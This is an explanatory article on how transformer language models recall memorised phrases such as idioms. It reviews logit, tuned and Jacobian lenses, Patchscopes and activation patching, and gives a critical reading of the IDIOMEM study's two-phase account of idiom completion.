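# How transformer language models recall memorised phrases in their early layers

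## What it means for a model to recall a phrase

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next. Most current language models are transformers, which are neural networks made of a stack of near-identical layers. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model predicts a very large body of text well. The model can then reproduce some of that text word for word. For example, it continues "play it by" with "ear". The meanings of "play", "it" and "by" don't lead to "ear", so the link must be stored somewhere in the weights.

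Researchers have traced much of this recall to the model's first layers, but they disagree about how it works there. Some think the early layers act as a table, in which a particular sequence of tokens selects a stored entry. Others think these layers compute a result from the parts of the sequence, and that the table is only a loose metaphor. Researchers also disagree about whether the later layers do more than raise the model's confidence in a word that the early layers have already selected.

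### From text to a probability

Before a transformer processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of items or more. The tokenizer keeps frequent words whole and splits rarer ones into pieces. "Play it by" typically becomes three tokens. The pieces of a split word may have little to do with the word itself. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with "northeastern", which the tokenizer for Meta's Llama 2 models splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern".

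Each token selects a vector from a table of embeddings. That vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps for each position in the text. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write everything that follows as a series of additions. If *x* is the vector at some position, one layer does this (leaving out a rescaling step):

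*x*′ = *x* + Attention(*x* and the vectors at all earlier positions)

*x*″ = *x*′ + FeedForward(*x*′)

Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel to move information between positions. At the position of "by", a head computes a weight for each of "play", "it" and "by", according to how well their vectors match the vector at "by" under a learned comparison. It then passes the three vectors through another learned matrix and adds their weighted sum to the stream at "by". Information flows only from left to right, so the vector at "play" never contains information from "by". To predict what follows "play it by", the model must therefore gather the information it needs at "by", the last position.

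The feed-forward layer (MLP or FFN in some papers) transforms each position on its own. It contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron *u* has an input vector *k*ᵤ and an output vector *v*ᵤ:

FeedForward(*x*) = Σᵤ *g*(*x* · *k*ᵤ) *v*ᵤ

Here *g* is a simple nonlinear function. When *x* matches *k*ᵤ, the neuron activates and adds *v*ᵤ to the stream in proportion to its activation. In 2021, Mor Geva and colleagues proposed reading this formula as a memory, in which the *k* vectors are keys that detect patterns in the text and the *v* vectors are the values stored under those keys. This makes the feed-forward layer the obvious place to look for stored phrases, but the formula applies to any feed-forward layer, whatever it has learned.

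After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the last position by an output matrix. The product is one raw score, or logit, for each token *w* in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

*p*(*w*) = exp(*z*_w) / Σᵥ exp(*z*_v)

Each layer only adds to the stream, so a researcher can split the logit of "ear" into contributions from every head and every feed-forward layer. A researcher can also use the logit lens, which applies the output step to the stream at a middle layer to show which tokens already have the highest logits.

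### Why attention has to come first

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) begins with a transformer that has no layers. The model embeds a token and passes the embedding straight to the output step. It can learn at most bigram statistics, which are how often each token follows each other token. These are enough to continue "Barack" with "Obama", but not "play it by" with "ear", because the prediction depends only on "by" and favours whatever usually follows that word.

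Adding any number of feed-forward layers alone would not help, because they process each position separately. Without attention, the vector at "by" would be the same in "play it by" as in "stand by" or "written by", apart from any information about its position in the text. At least one attention step has to carry information from the earlier words to "by" before any component there can single out "ear" as the next word.

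A single attention head is poorly suited to recalling phrases because it cannot treat several words as one combination. In the one-layer models without feed-forward layers that Elhage and colleagues studied, a head that attends back to "keep" can make "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". The same head must then also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because the word it attends to determines which next tokens it promotes, and the current word determines only how strongly it attends. A neuron after the attention step can respond to the combination. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a hypothetical circuit for "Nobel Peace Prize". A head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the mixture of the two by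 raising the logit of "Prize". Heimersheim and Nanda note that real circuits are much messier, but any account of phrase recall needs both the copying head and the combining neuron in some form.

A model with layers still computes the single-token guess. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched models of up to about 1 billion parameters for small sets of weights that still reproduce bigram predictions when every other weight outside the embeddings and the rescaling steps is set to zero. About 10 million weights were enough, whatever the size of the model, and the largest share was in the first feed-forward layer. In Pythia 1B, a public research model, 0.17% of the weights gave predictions whose surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability of the actual next token) correlated at 0.959 with that of true bigram statistics. The first layer therefore already helps produce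 a default guess from the current token, which recall of a phrase often has to override.

### Completion and recognition

"Recall" can refer to two different abilities. Phrase completion is predicting the next token of a memorised phrase from the tokens before it. Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) study completion in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*. They give the model all but the last word of an idiom, such as "play it by ear", and examine what it predicts next. Phrase recognition happens one step later, when the model has read the last token of the phrase and forms a representation of the whole phrase at that token. Researchers call this joining of several tokens into one representation detokenization.

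| Phrase | Completion | Recognition |
|---|---|---|
| play it by ear | At "by": is "ear" the likeliest next token? | At "ear": does the vector represent improvising, or a part of the body? |
| Princess of Wales | At "of": is "Wales" the likeliest next token? | At "Wales": does the vector represent a person, or a country? |
| Hawai + i | At "Hawai": is "i" the likeliest next token? | At "i": does the vector represent the islands, or a letter? |

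A model can complete a phrase without being able to recognise it, and vice versa. A transformer with no layers completes "Barack" with "Obama", but it cannot recognise the name because it has no information about "Barack" at the position of "Obama". This example demonstrates only the first case, and only in a toy model.

Conversely, a model may give the last word of a phrase a low probability and still interpret the phrase correctly once it has read that word. "Break a leg" is an example. Haviv and colleagues left such short idioms out of their tests because "break a" could just as well be followed by "window", "promise" or "heart". Feucht and colleagues name the same idiom as one that a model has to store as a unit, since its meaning does not follow from "break" and "leg". Similarly, "Princess of" can be followed by "Monaco" or "Denmark" as well as "Wales".

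There is also evidence that a model can recognise a word even when it is very unlikely to be able to complete it. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) took words that the tokenizer keeps whole, such as "cats", and fed them to Llama 2 7B in random pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". Such splits would rarely if ever appear in training, so the model probably did not learn to predict "ts" after "ca". Yet in the middle layers, for more than 80% of the words, the vector at the last piece was closer to the embedding of the original word than to that of any other token. The paper did not measure completion on these words, so the model's likely failure to complete them is an inference from how rare the splits are.

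Recognising a phrase and completing it can overlap in time. Feucht and colleagues point out that a model cannot attach facts about Seattle to "Space" before it reads "Needle", because the text might be about "Space Jam" or a space station. They add in a footnote that "The Eiff" may already be enough to identify the Eiffel Tower. When the start of a phrase has only one plausible continuation, recognition can start before the phrase ends, and these are also the cases where completion is easy.

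The distinction also determines which method is suitable. Kaplan and colleagues wanted to find out which word the model had just read, so they compared their vectors with the input embeddings. The output matrix would have shown which token the model predicted next. *Patchscopes* (2024), which describes a family of methods for decoding internal vectors, similarly argues that readings through the output vocabulary reflect prediction rather than the processing of input. It adds that they fail particularly in early layers, where a model works out which entity a name refers to. If such a reading finds nothing sensible at "Wales" in an early layer, recognition may still have taken place there.

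### Copying from the text, and facts without fixed words

A model can also complete "play it by" without having memorised the phrase. If "play it by ear" occurred a page earlier, the model can copy "ear" from there. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the attention heads responsible. One head copies information about each token into the next position. A second head in a later layer, the induction head, uses this information. When the current token is A, it attends to the token B that followed an earlier A and raises the probability that B comes next. This works for any A and B. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads using repeated sequences of random tokens, where memory from training could not help.

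In recall from the weights, by contrast, the phrase appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model must have learned the connection between its words in training. A careful experiment on recall therefore keeps the full phrase out of the preceding text. Haviv and colleagues' prompts, which each contain the beginning of one idiom, meet this condition. Ordinary text may not, because names and set phrases tend to recur within a document.

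Another reason to treat facts separately is that they have no fixed wording, unlike phrases such as "play it by ear". "The continent of Kuwait is Asia" and "Kuwait is a country in Western Asia" both express the fact that Kuwait lies in Asia. A model that completes one of these sentences may have stored the sentence or the fact, or it may be guessing from clues. Haviv and colleagues observe, for example, that the name alone in "Federico López was born in" suggests a Spanish-speaking country. Research on facts is still relevant to phrases, especially to the recognition of names, but correct answers about Kuwait do not show that a model retrieves word sequences.

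### Ablation and activation patching

Decoding a vector shows that it contains some information, but not whether the model uses it. To find out, researchers interfere with the computation. The simplest way is ablation, in which they remove a component's output, by setting it to zero or to its average over many texts, and check what goes wrong. Haviv and colleagues, for instance, set parts of the feed-forward output to zero in up to three neighbouring layers and counted how often the predicted last word of an idiom changed.

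Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda take two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations (the vectors it computes between input and output). Then they run it on the Colosseum prompt, replace one activation with its saved counterpart, and measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Everything the prompts share, such as the language and the request for a place, stays constant, so a shift points to components that handle the difference between the landmarks.

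The direction of copying affects which parts of the "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit an experiment finds. Suppose the second prompt consists of random words. Copying activations from the random run into the intact one tests which components are necessary. Replacing the embedding of either word, the head's output or the neuron's output stops the model from predicting "Prize". Copying from the intact run into the random one tests which components are sufficient. Apart from restoring both embeddings, only restoring the neuron brings "Prize" back, because the neuron's saved output was computed using the head's output. Restoring the head alone does nothing, since the neuron also depends on "Peace". An experimenter who ran only the second test might conclude that one neuron stores the whole phrase and overlook the attention step on which it depends.

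Ablation can make a component seem less or more important to recall than it is. Other components sometimes compensate for the missing one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that such backups restore about 70% of the lost effect, so a small drop in performance does not prove that the component was unimportant. Chang and Bergen found that removing the bigram weights, which lie mostly in feed-forward layers and above all in the first, drastically damages a model's predictions in general. If a model can't recall an idiom without its first layer, the cause may therefore have little to do with idioms. Replacing values with zeros can also put a model in states that never arise in normal use. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that different metrics and different ways of corrupting the prompt could lead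 to different interpretations.

### Why researchers use small models

Most of this research uses models of about 100 million to 7 billion parameters, which count as small or mid-sized today. GPT-2 large, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 774 million, and Llama 2 7B is at the upper end. The models' weights are public, so anyone can intervene in them, and they need little enough computing power to run repeatedly. Olsson and colleagues drew on more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads across 34 transformers. The evidence is weaker for larger models. They rated their evidence that induction heads account for most learning from context as causal for small models and only correlational for large ones. Elhage and colleagues started with the simplest models in the hope that patterns found there would reappear in larger ones. Researchers still have to test each larger model to find out whether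 phrase recall takes the same form there.

Layer numbers are not always directly comparable between models. Feucht and colleagues number the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B from 0, while Haviv and colleagues count from 1, so the same number can refer to neighbouring layers. A model's total number of layers also matters, since the fifth layer of a shallow model may lie near its middle.

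## Reading a prediction before the last layer

The logit lens is possible because every layer leaves a vector of the same length in the residual stream, so the output matrix can multiply any of them. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020) and tried it on GPT-2.

Write *h*_ℓ for the vector at one position after layer ℓ, *W* for the output matrix and Norm for the rescaling step that comes before it. The reading at layer ℓ is then

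LogitLens(*h*_ℓ) = softmax(*W* · Norm(*h*_ℓ))

For "play it by", a researcher saves the vector at "by" after a given layer, such as layer 10, and applies this formula to find the probability and rank of "ear". Rank is a token's position in the vocabulary when sorted by logit, with the top token at 0. The method needs no training, and repeating it at every layer gives a curve showing how the probability or rank of "ear" changes through the model.

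Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write out what this shortcut omits. Because each layer adds its output to the stream, the model's actual prediction is

softmax(*W* · Norm(*h*_ℓ + everything the later layers add))

The logit lens sets the last term to zero, so it gives the prediction the model would make if all the later layers added nothing, which never happens in training. The method works better on some models than on others, and it works well on GPT-2.

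### What the lens showed in GPT-2

nostalgebraist used the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and fed it part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The early layers gave either nonsense or simple guesses, often of the right part of speech. Better guesses appeared towards the middle, and the remaining layers adjusted them. After "GPT-3, an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" before the model settled on "oregressive". After "model with 175" it showed "million", and the model eventually predicted a comma, although the next word was "billion". One could guess "oreceptor" from "aut" alone, so it may be an instance of the bigram guesses that Chang and Bergen trace largely to the first layer.

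The top guess at each layer shows only which of the 50,257 logits is largest, so the post also tracked the rank of the model's final top guess at each layer. By the middle layers, this token was usually near the top, even when another token still ranked first.

In a third view, the reading after a single layer looked more like the model's final prediction than like the token it had just read, and nostalgebraist at first concluded that GPT-2 discards its input almost at once. This view used the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A reader pointed out that it is not symmetric. When nostalgebraist measured from the input instead of the output, the sudden change was much smaller, so part of it had come from the choice of measure. The input token also often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands.

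### One steady rise, two apparent phases

Rank and probability can create a similar illusion. Suppose that a model has 50,000 tokens other than "ear", and that their logits follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Hold these fixed and let the logit *z* of "ear" rise steadily from layer to layer. The expected rank of "ear" is the number of tokens still above it:

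rank = 50,000 × (1 − Φ(*z*))

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. For the probability, the average of *e*ˣ over a standard normal *x* is √*e*, or about 1.65, so the competitors contribute about 82,400 to the sum in the softmax:

*p* ≈ *e*ᶻ / (*e*ᶻ + 82,400)

| Logit of "ear" | Expected rank | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,900 | 0.00003 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 0.00009 |
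| 3 | 67 | 0.0002 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.0007 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.66 |

"Ear" typically overtakes its strongest competitor at a logit of about 4.2, when its probability is still below one in a thousand. Its probability doesn't reach one half until the logit is about 11.3. In a plot by layer, the rank improves quickly and then stops improving, after which the probability seems to rise suddenly, even though the underlying process hasn't changed.

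The rank stops improving once "ear" reaches first place. The probability grows from the beginning, by a factor of twenty between logits 1 and 4, but this growth is invisible on an axis that runs from 0 to 1 because the combined total of 50,000 small terms still far outweighs the term for "ear". On a logarithmic axis the probability would climb in an almost straight line until it came close to 1.

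In real models, the logits do not follow a normal distribution exactly, and later layers move the competitors as well as the target. Two separate mechanisms could also produce these curves. One set of layers might push "ear" to the top, and another might then multiply every logit by the same factor, which raises the probability of the leading token without changing the order. Haviv and colleagues describe two phases in the completion of idioms, candidate promotion and confidence boosting, but the curves alone can't establish that the model does two different things. Evidence about the components behind each phase could establish this. A plot of the lead that "ear" has over its nearest rival would at least show whether the lead grows at a steady rate.

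### Correcting the lens for each layer

The logit lens fails on some models. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, which has 32 layers, Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top token in more than half the layers was often the one the model had just read. A researcher who used the logit lens to find out where GPT-Neo recalls "ear" would probably conclude that it happens late, even if it happens early.

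Plausible readings can be skewed too. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probability for each token over many texts and compared the results with the same averages for the model's final output. An early layer has less information, so its predictions for each text should be less certain, but on average they should not favour particular tokens more than the final output does. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the two sets of averages differed by about 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a model 75 times its size, differed by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

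They suggest two reasons. The later layers add something that isn't zero on average, so leaving them out shifts every reading. The layers also don't all use the same coordinates, and the same direction in the residual stream may represent different things at layer 5 and at the end. In Pythia 12B, the way the components of the vectors vary together became less similar the further apart two layers were. The tuned lens has a correction for each problem:

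TunedLens(*h*_ℓ) = softmax(*W* · Norm(*A*_ℓ *h*_ℓ + *b*_ℓ))

The vector *b*_ℓ stands in for the average contribution of the missing layers, and the matrix *A*_ℓ converts the coordinates of layer ℓ into those of the last layer. Training keeps the model's weights frozen and adjusts only *A*_ℓ and *b*_ℓ, separately for each layer, to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's final distribution. Because the target is the model's own output rather than the word that actually comes next, training doesn't push the lens to learn information that the model hasn't learned. Belrose and colleagues could train a full set of lenses in under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. In the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every depth they tested, and in GPT-Neo 2.7B it was far less biased.

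The training target also has a drawback. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the inventors of a newer lens object that, on prompts requiring an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to show the final answer where the intermediate concept should appear. Training rewards *A*_ℓ for using any clue that predicts the final output, including clues that the model itself turns into a prediction only in later layers. If a tuned lens shows "ear" at layer 5, the model may already favour "ear" there, or the vector may just differ enough from the vectors in other contexts for *A*_ℓ to supply "ear" itself. This ambiguity matters particularly for memorised phrases, because researchers want to locate the step where the model goes from a recognisable context to a fixed next word.

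### Early layers through different lenses

The choice of lens matters most in the early layers. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, cut Wikipedia passages off at random points and recorded the top token at each layer. With the tuned lens, more than 75% of the top tokens after the first layer of Pythia 6.9B were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with 33% of the model's final predictions. With the logit lens, tokens outside the thousand most frequent dominated the early layers. Researchers using different lenses might therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same vectors about whether early layers favour common or rare tokens.

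Gupta and colleagues trust the tuned lens and ran two checks on it. In the first, the average probability it gave each token in early layers matched the model's final average, while the logit lens gave common tokens far too little probability. This is weak evidence about what the layers contain, because training pushes the tuned lens towards that match, and *b*_ℓ alone could reproduce the overall word frequencies even if *h*_ℓ contained nothing useful. The second check is more convincing, though it covered only one word. They cut the influence of "the" on the training loss by a factor of 1,000 and retrained the lens, and "the" was still the second most common top token in the early layers of Pythia 6.9B.

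The lens also affects where a computation appears to begin, so a claim that a model recalls a phrase "by layer 10" depends partly on the lens used. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) found that decoding accuracy in the middle layers was about 5–8% with the raw lens and about 30–36% with a learned one, the tuned lens. For one completion traced in detail, the raw lens showed the relevant components only at layers 9 to 11, while the tuned lens showed them six layers earlier.

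The newest lens doesn't settle what happens at the start of the model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which replaces all the later layers with a matrix of average derivatives:

*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*_ℓ

JacobianLens(*h*_ℓ) = softmax(*W* · Norm(*J*_ℓ *h*_ℓ))

The derivative measures how a small change to the vector at layer ℓ would move the final vector at the same position and at all later ones. Averaging the derivative over a thousand prompts gives the usual effect of such a change. The lens therefore picks up words that the model is disposed to produce later, as well as the next token. The lens's readings are noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model.

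A comparison of lenses in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the model Minerva 7B, gives similar evidence. The authors looked for tokens that the model suppresses in its output. In the first 35% of the layers, the Jacobian lens found such tokens on 14 prompts and the logit lens on 12. Six prompts were found only by the Jacobian lens and four only by the logit lens, which the authors interpret as noise. There is also a mathematical objection to the averaging. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that a derivative describes a model only near the point where it is computed, and that an average of many derivatives need not behave like any of them.

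### Turning a vector into a description

Each of these lenses, in its basic form, returns a list of single tokens. "Princess of Wales" is not a single token, so even a perfect reading at "Wales" could not list it. To study how models recognise whole phrases, researchers need a method that can return more than single tokens. *Patchscopes* uses activation patching between two unrelated prompts to have the model generate a description of one of its own vectors.

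Its best-known example uses Vicuna 13B, a chat model with 40 layers. The researchers run the model on "Diana, Princess of Wales" and save the vector at "Wales" after layer ℓ. They then run it on a second prompt that lists three names with short descriptions (Syria as a country in the Middle East, Leonardo DiCaprio as an American actor, and Samsung as an electronics company) and ends with the placeholder "x". At layer ℓ of this run, they replace the vector at "x" with the saved one and let the model continue. The model follows the pattern of the list and describes whatever the inserted vector represents.

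| Layer of the saved vector | Description the model generates |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | a country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | a country in Europe |
| 4 | a title of female sovereigns and queens consort |
| 5 | the title of the Prince of Wales's wife |
| 6 | Diana, the first wife of Prince Charles |

The model seems to add the words of the name to the vector at "Wales" from right to left. *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) describes this reverse order as a recurring pattern in the names it covers, but adds that nobody has studied it at scale. "Alexander the Great" is another example. In Pythia 12B, the descriptions at "Great" refer first to Great Britain, then to the Great Depression and Wall Street, and then to Alexander at layer 5. The early descriptions depend on the model. For "Will Smith", they begin with the Smithsonian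 in Vicuna and the gun maker Smith & Wesson in Pythia, but in both models they refer to the actor within three layers.

*Patchscopes* also tested 200 popular and 200 obscure names, using the first ten layers of Vicuna. The generated descriptions became more similar to Wikipedia's up to about layer 5, then slowly less similar. The obscure names scored much lower throughout. The decline after layer 5 could come from the patching method rather than from the model losing the name. For "Paris Hilton", the model describes a socialite at layers 5 and 6, but from layer 7 it describes a placeholder for a variable. Patching at layer 7 leaves the earlier layers of the second run unchanged, so the position still contains "x" in those layers, and the words generated afterwards can attend to it.

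By layer 6, attention has carried enough of the name to "Wales" to identify Diana. The second prompt contains neither "Diana" nor "Princess", so that information must have come with the vector. The example doesn't establish that Vicuna recognises her at layer 6, because the layers after the patch can still process the vector. They may join "Diana", "Princess" and "Wales" into one person if the vector contains the three only as separate pieces. They may also recall that Diana was famous for her humanitarian work, which the generated description mentions.

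How well the method works in early layers also depends on what the researcher wants to know. For next-token prediction, *Patchscopes* inserted vectors into a prompt that repeats tokens and compared the results with the logit lens and a version of the tuned lens. In four models of 6 to 13 billion parameters, this patching was the most accurate method from layer 10 upwards. In the first ten layers all three methods did badly, and the tuned lens was slightly ahead. Patching reveals more about "Wales" at layer 4 because the second prompt produces a description of what the model has read, but it has no comparable advantage for detecting a prediction of "ear" at "by".

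A later comparison suggests that a positive result from the logit lens deserves more trust than a negative one. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested whether the logit lens and a Patchscope agreed on the answer the model was committed to, over 8,864 steps of written reasoning by three models. At middle layers they agreed on 75.6% of steps, and in nearly all the others the Patchscope detected the correct answer and the logit lens missed it. The layers after the patch may have produced some of these extra detections. The models were also solving reasoning problems, so the agreement rate may not apply to the early layers of a model completing an idiom.

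### Checking whether the model uses what a lens shows

Even an accurate reading may pick out something the model doesn't use, as *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) shows with linear probes, which are formulas fitted to read a quantity from a vector. In one test, the probes read the decade that Llama 2 7B associates with an input. Ordinary least-squares probes fitted the data best, but changing the vector along the direction they found hardly changed the model's output. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, read the vector less accurately, but with the right penalty it found directions that mostly changed the output as expected. Although a tuned lens is not a probe, its matrix is also a linear map trained to predict well, so the same problem could affect it.

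Belrose and colleagues tested for it. At layer 18 of 24 in Pythia 410M, they searched for the directions that most influenced the tuned lens. They then erased each direction from the model's vectors, by setting it to its average value, and measured how much the final output changed. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a strong effect on the lens but a weak one on the model. In Pythia 160M, they also checked whether an intervention changed the lens's prediction and the final output in the same way. The agreement was higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens, and it was higher in later layers for both. The causal support is therefore weakest in the first layers, which are the focus of much of the research on phrases.

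In multiple-choice questions, the tuned lens showed the permitted answers gathering at the top of the ranking before the model chose among them. Gupta and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They copied a vector from a sentiment question, which permits "positive" or "negative", into a question with the options A to D. When they patched early layers, the model still answered with a letter. When they patched beyond a certain layer, it answered "positive" or "negative". The lens predicted the layer of this switch well in GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 7B. In Llama 3 8B it placed the switch at too late a layer, partly because "neutral", which wasn't an option, ranked near the top in the middle layers.

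A model can also rely on information that a lens does not show at the position being read. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that contained "when people say plasma" and later repeated "when people say". The model correctly predicted "plasma" the second time, but the word rose to the top only in the last few layers. Until then, it was available at its earlier position in the text, where attention could fetch it. *PatchLens* (2026) points out more generally that information a model needs later may never appear among the top tokens, and that later layers may overwrite a token that does. In the "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, a lens at "Peace" would show "Prize" rising only after the neuron had acted, and would not show the attention head that had brought "Nobel" there.

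## Two phases in the completion of idioms

Most of the evidence for recall in early layers comes from a study of idioms by Haviv and colleagues (EACL 2023). They used the logit lens to track the model's prediction for the last word of each idiom from layer to layer. When the model had memorised the idiom, the correct word rose to the top of the ranking while its probability was still close to zero. They concluded that the model retrieves a memorised phrase in its early layers and raises the probability of the predicted word in its upper layers.

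### Phrases that call for memory

A model can predict the next word correctly without recalling a memorised phrase. For example, it may use general information about travel to continue "to get there fast, you can take this" with "train", and "road" or "plane" would also be correct. Haviv and colleagues therefore set two criteria for choosing sequences whose correct completion would be good evidence of recall. The prompt must have only one correct continuation, whatever text surrounds it. It must also be irreducible, meaning that changing or removing any part of the prompt stops that continuation from being the only correct one.

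"Crying over spilt" meets both criteria. Based on meaning alone, a model could continue with any drink, and neither "crying over" nor "over spilt" is closely related to "milk". "It's raining cats and" also has a single correct continuation, but a model could predict "dogs" from "cats" without having read the idiom, so it fails the second criterion.

The criteria describe the text, so one list serves for every model, which makes models easier to compare. Earlier methods counted a text as memorised if its presence in the training data had changed a model's behaviour, so every model, and often every training run, had its own list. The fixed list leaves out much that models have probably memorised, such as "break a leg", because the criteria are sufficient for recall but not necessary.

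The researchers built the list by combining three existing collections of idioms with a set from the website of Education First, a language-teaching company. They then used three filters to remove 55.7% of the roughly 1,800 idioms. The first filter removed the 48.5% that had fewer than four words, because short prompts tend to have many continuations.

The second filter removed idioms, such as "go back to the drawing board", whose endings models could guess from a fragment of the prompt. Four models (GPT-2 medium, RoBERTa, T5 and ELECTRA) received fragments of up to four words, and an idiom was removed if at least three models predicted its ending from some fragment. The third filter compared the ending with each word of the prompt using GloVe, a set of word vectors that places related words close together. It removed idioms with a similarity above 0.75, such as "boys will be boys".

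The remaining 814 idioms, which average 4.7 words, form the IDIOMEM dataset. They include "think outside the box" and "make a mountain out of a molehill". The filters test uniqueness only by length, so they enforce it less strictly than irreducibility. For example, "play it by" has three words but can still end in either "ear" or "the book".

### Which idioms the models complete

Haviv and colleagues tested two sizes of GPT-2 and two of BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides. For BERT, they added a blank and a full stop after the prompt. They counted an idiom as memorised if the model's top prediction was the first token of the missing word.

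| Model | Parameters | Layers | Memorised idioms | Share of IDIOMEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 24 | 364 | 44.7% |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 36 | 392 | 48.2% |
| BERT base | 110 million | 12 | 230 | 28.3% |
| BERT large | 340 million | 24 | 305 | 37.5% |

The other idioms formed a "non-memorised" set. The paper concedes that this set may include phrases a model has stored but failed to complete, and a later study suggests that such cases can be common. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization or Reasoning?*, ran a similar completion test on newer models with idioms in six languages. They then asked a five-option multiple-choice question about each idiom's meaning, and gave credit only if the model chose correctly with the options in three different orders. OpenAI's GPT-4o identified the meaning of 96.4% of the English idioms it had completed and 90.4%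 of those it had not.

Some of those meanings may be guessable from the words, and GPT-4o is much more capable than GPT-2. Still, a failed completion is poor evidence that a model hasn't stored the phrase. If GPT-2 has stored many of the phrases in its non-memorised set, comparing the two sets probably understates how much recall matters.

### The rank and probability curves

For every prompt, the researchers recorded at each layer the rank and probability of the token that the model finally predicted. For a non-memorised idiom, this token is a wrong word. They did the same for random Wikipedia passages of similar length and averaged the results within each of the three sets.

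In GPT-2 large, the average rank for memorised idioms fell from about 3,000 to nearly 0 by layer 20 of 36 (counting from 1), while the average probability stayed below 0.1. The paper calls this phase candidate promotion. In the next phase, confidence boosting, the probability rose steeply. It ended above 0.6 in all four models, compared with about 0.2 for non-memorised idioms and Wikipedia text. For these, the two phases were less pronounced and often hard to tell apart.

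The memorised endings also started lower in the ranking. In GPT-2 medium their average starting rank was about 6,000, compared with 3,000 for non-memorised idioms, and in GPT-2 large the ranks were 3,000 and 1,500. Haviv and colleagues attribute this to the amount of context each prediction needs. Early layers can produce many ordinary predictions from local patterns such as common bigrams, but predicting "ear" requires the whole phrase "play it by".

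They considered a simpler explanation, that idioms end in rarer words, but set it aside because the starting rank correlated only weakly with the word's frequency in Wikipedia (between −0.22 and −0.18 in three models, and +0.15 in BERT large). These are Pearson correlations, which measure how well a straight line fits the data. Ranks and word frequencies are both extremely skewed, so even a strong relationship could produce a small correlation. Gupta and colleagues, whose tuned-lens readings showed early layers favouring very frequent tokens, also conclude that models settle function words such as "the" earlier than content words. Idioms in IDIOMEM typically end in a content word like "milk" or "box", while a random position in a Wikipedia article is often followed by "of" or "the". Part of the difference between the curves may therefore come from the kind of word and not from memory.

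### How early the ranking settles

The paper uses "early" loosely when it concludes that a model retrieves the phrase in its "early layers", since layer 20 of GPT-2 large is past the middle of the network. The term fits GPT-2 medium better, where the researchers associate candidate promotion with the first 10 of 24 layers.

The average rank is also a poor guide to when the word that completes a typical idiom reaches the top. One word ranked 20,000th adds as much to the average as a thousand words ranked 20th, so the average approaches 0 only once even the slowest idioms are near the top. Most idioms in GPT-2 large may have reached the top well before layer 20.

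The idioms' initial ranks vary widely in GPT-2 medium. The paper uses k-means clustering, which groups similar cases, to sort the 364 memorised idioms into seven groups by their rank and probability at each layer. One group, with 55% of the idioms, already had a low initial rank, so there was little promotion left to observe in it. If the average initial rank for this group was close to 0, the average for the other 45% must have been around 13,000 to produce the overall average of 6,000. The average curve would then describe neither set of idioms.

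One possible reason is that the first layer had already retrieved the phrase, since even a single layer has an attention step that can bring information from "play" and "it" to "by". Another is that the default guess from the last word or two favoured the right ending. IDIOMEM's filters remove an idiom if fragments of the prompt make its ending the top prediction, but they keep one whose ending ranks 30th. The clusters don't show which explanation is right. Measuring the ending's rank at the same layer, with only fragments of the prompt as input, could help distinguish them, because a default guess would give the ending a similar rank without the rest of the idiom.

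All seven groups showed the later rise in probability, and each group's final average was above 0.5. A logit that grew by the same amount at every layer would also produce a fall in rank followed by a rise in probability, so the order of the two phases is not evidence that the model first retrieves a word and then does something else with it.

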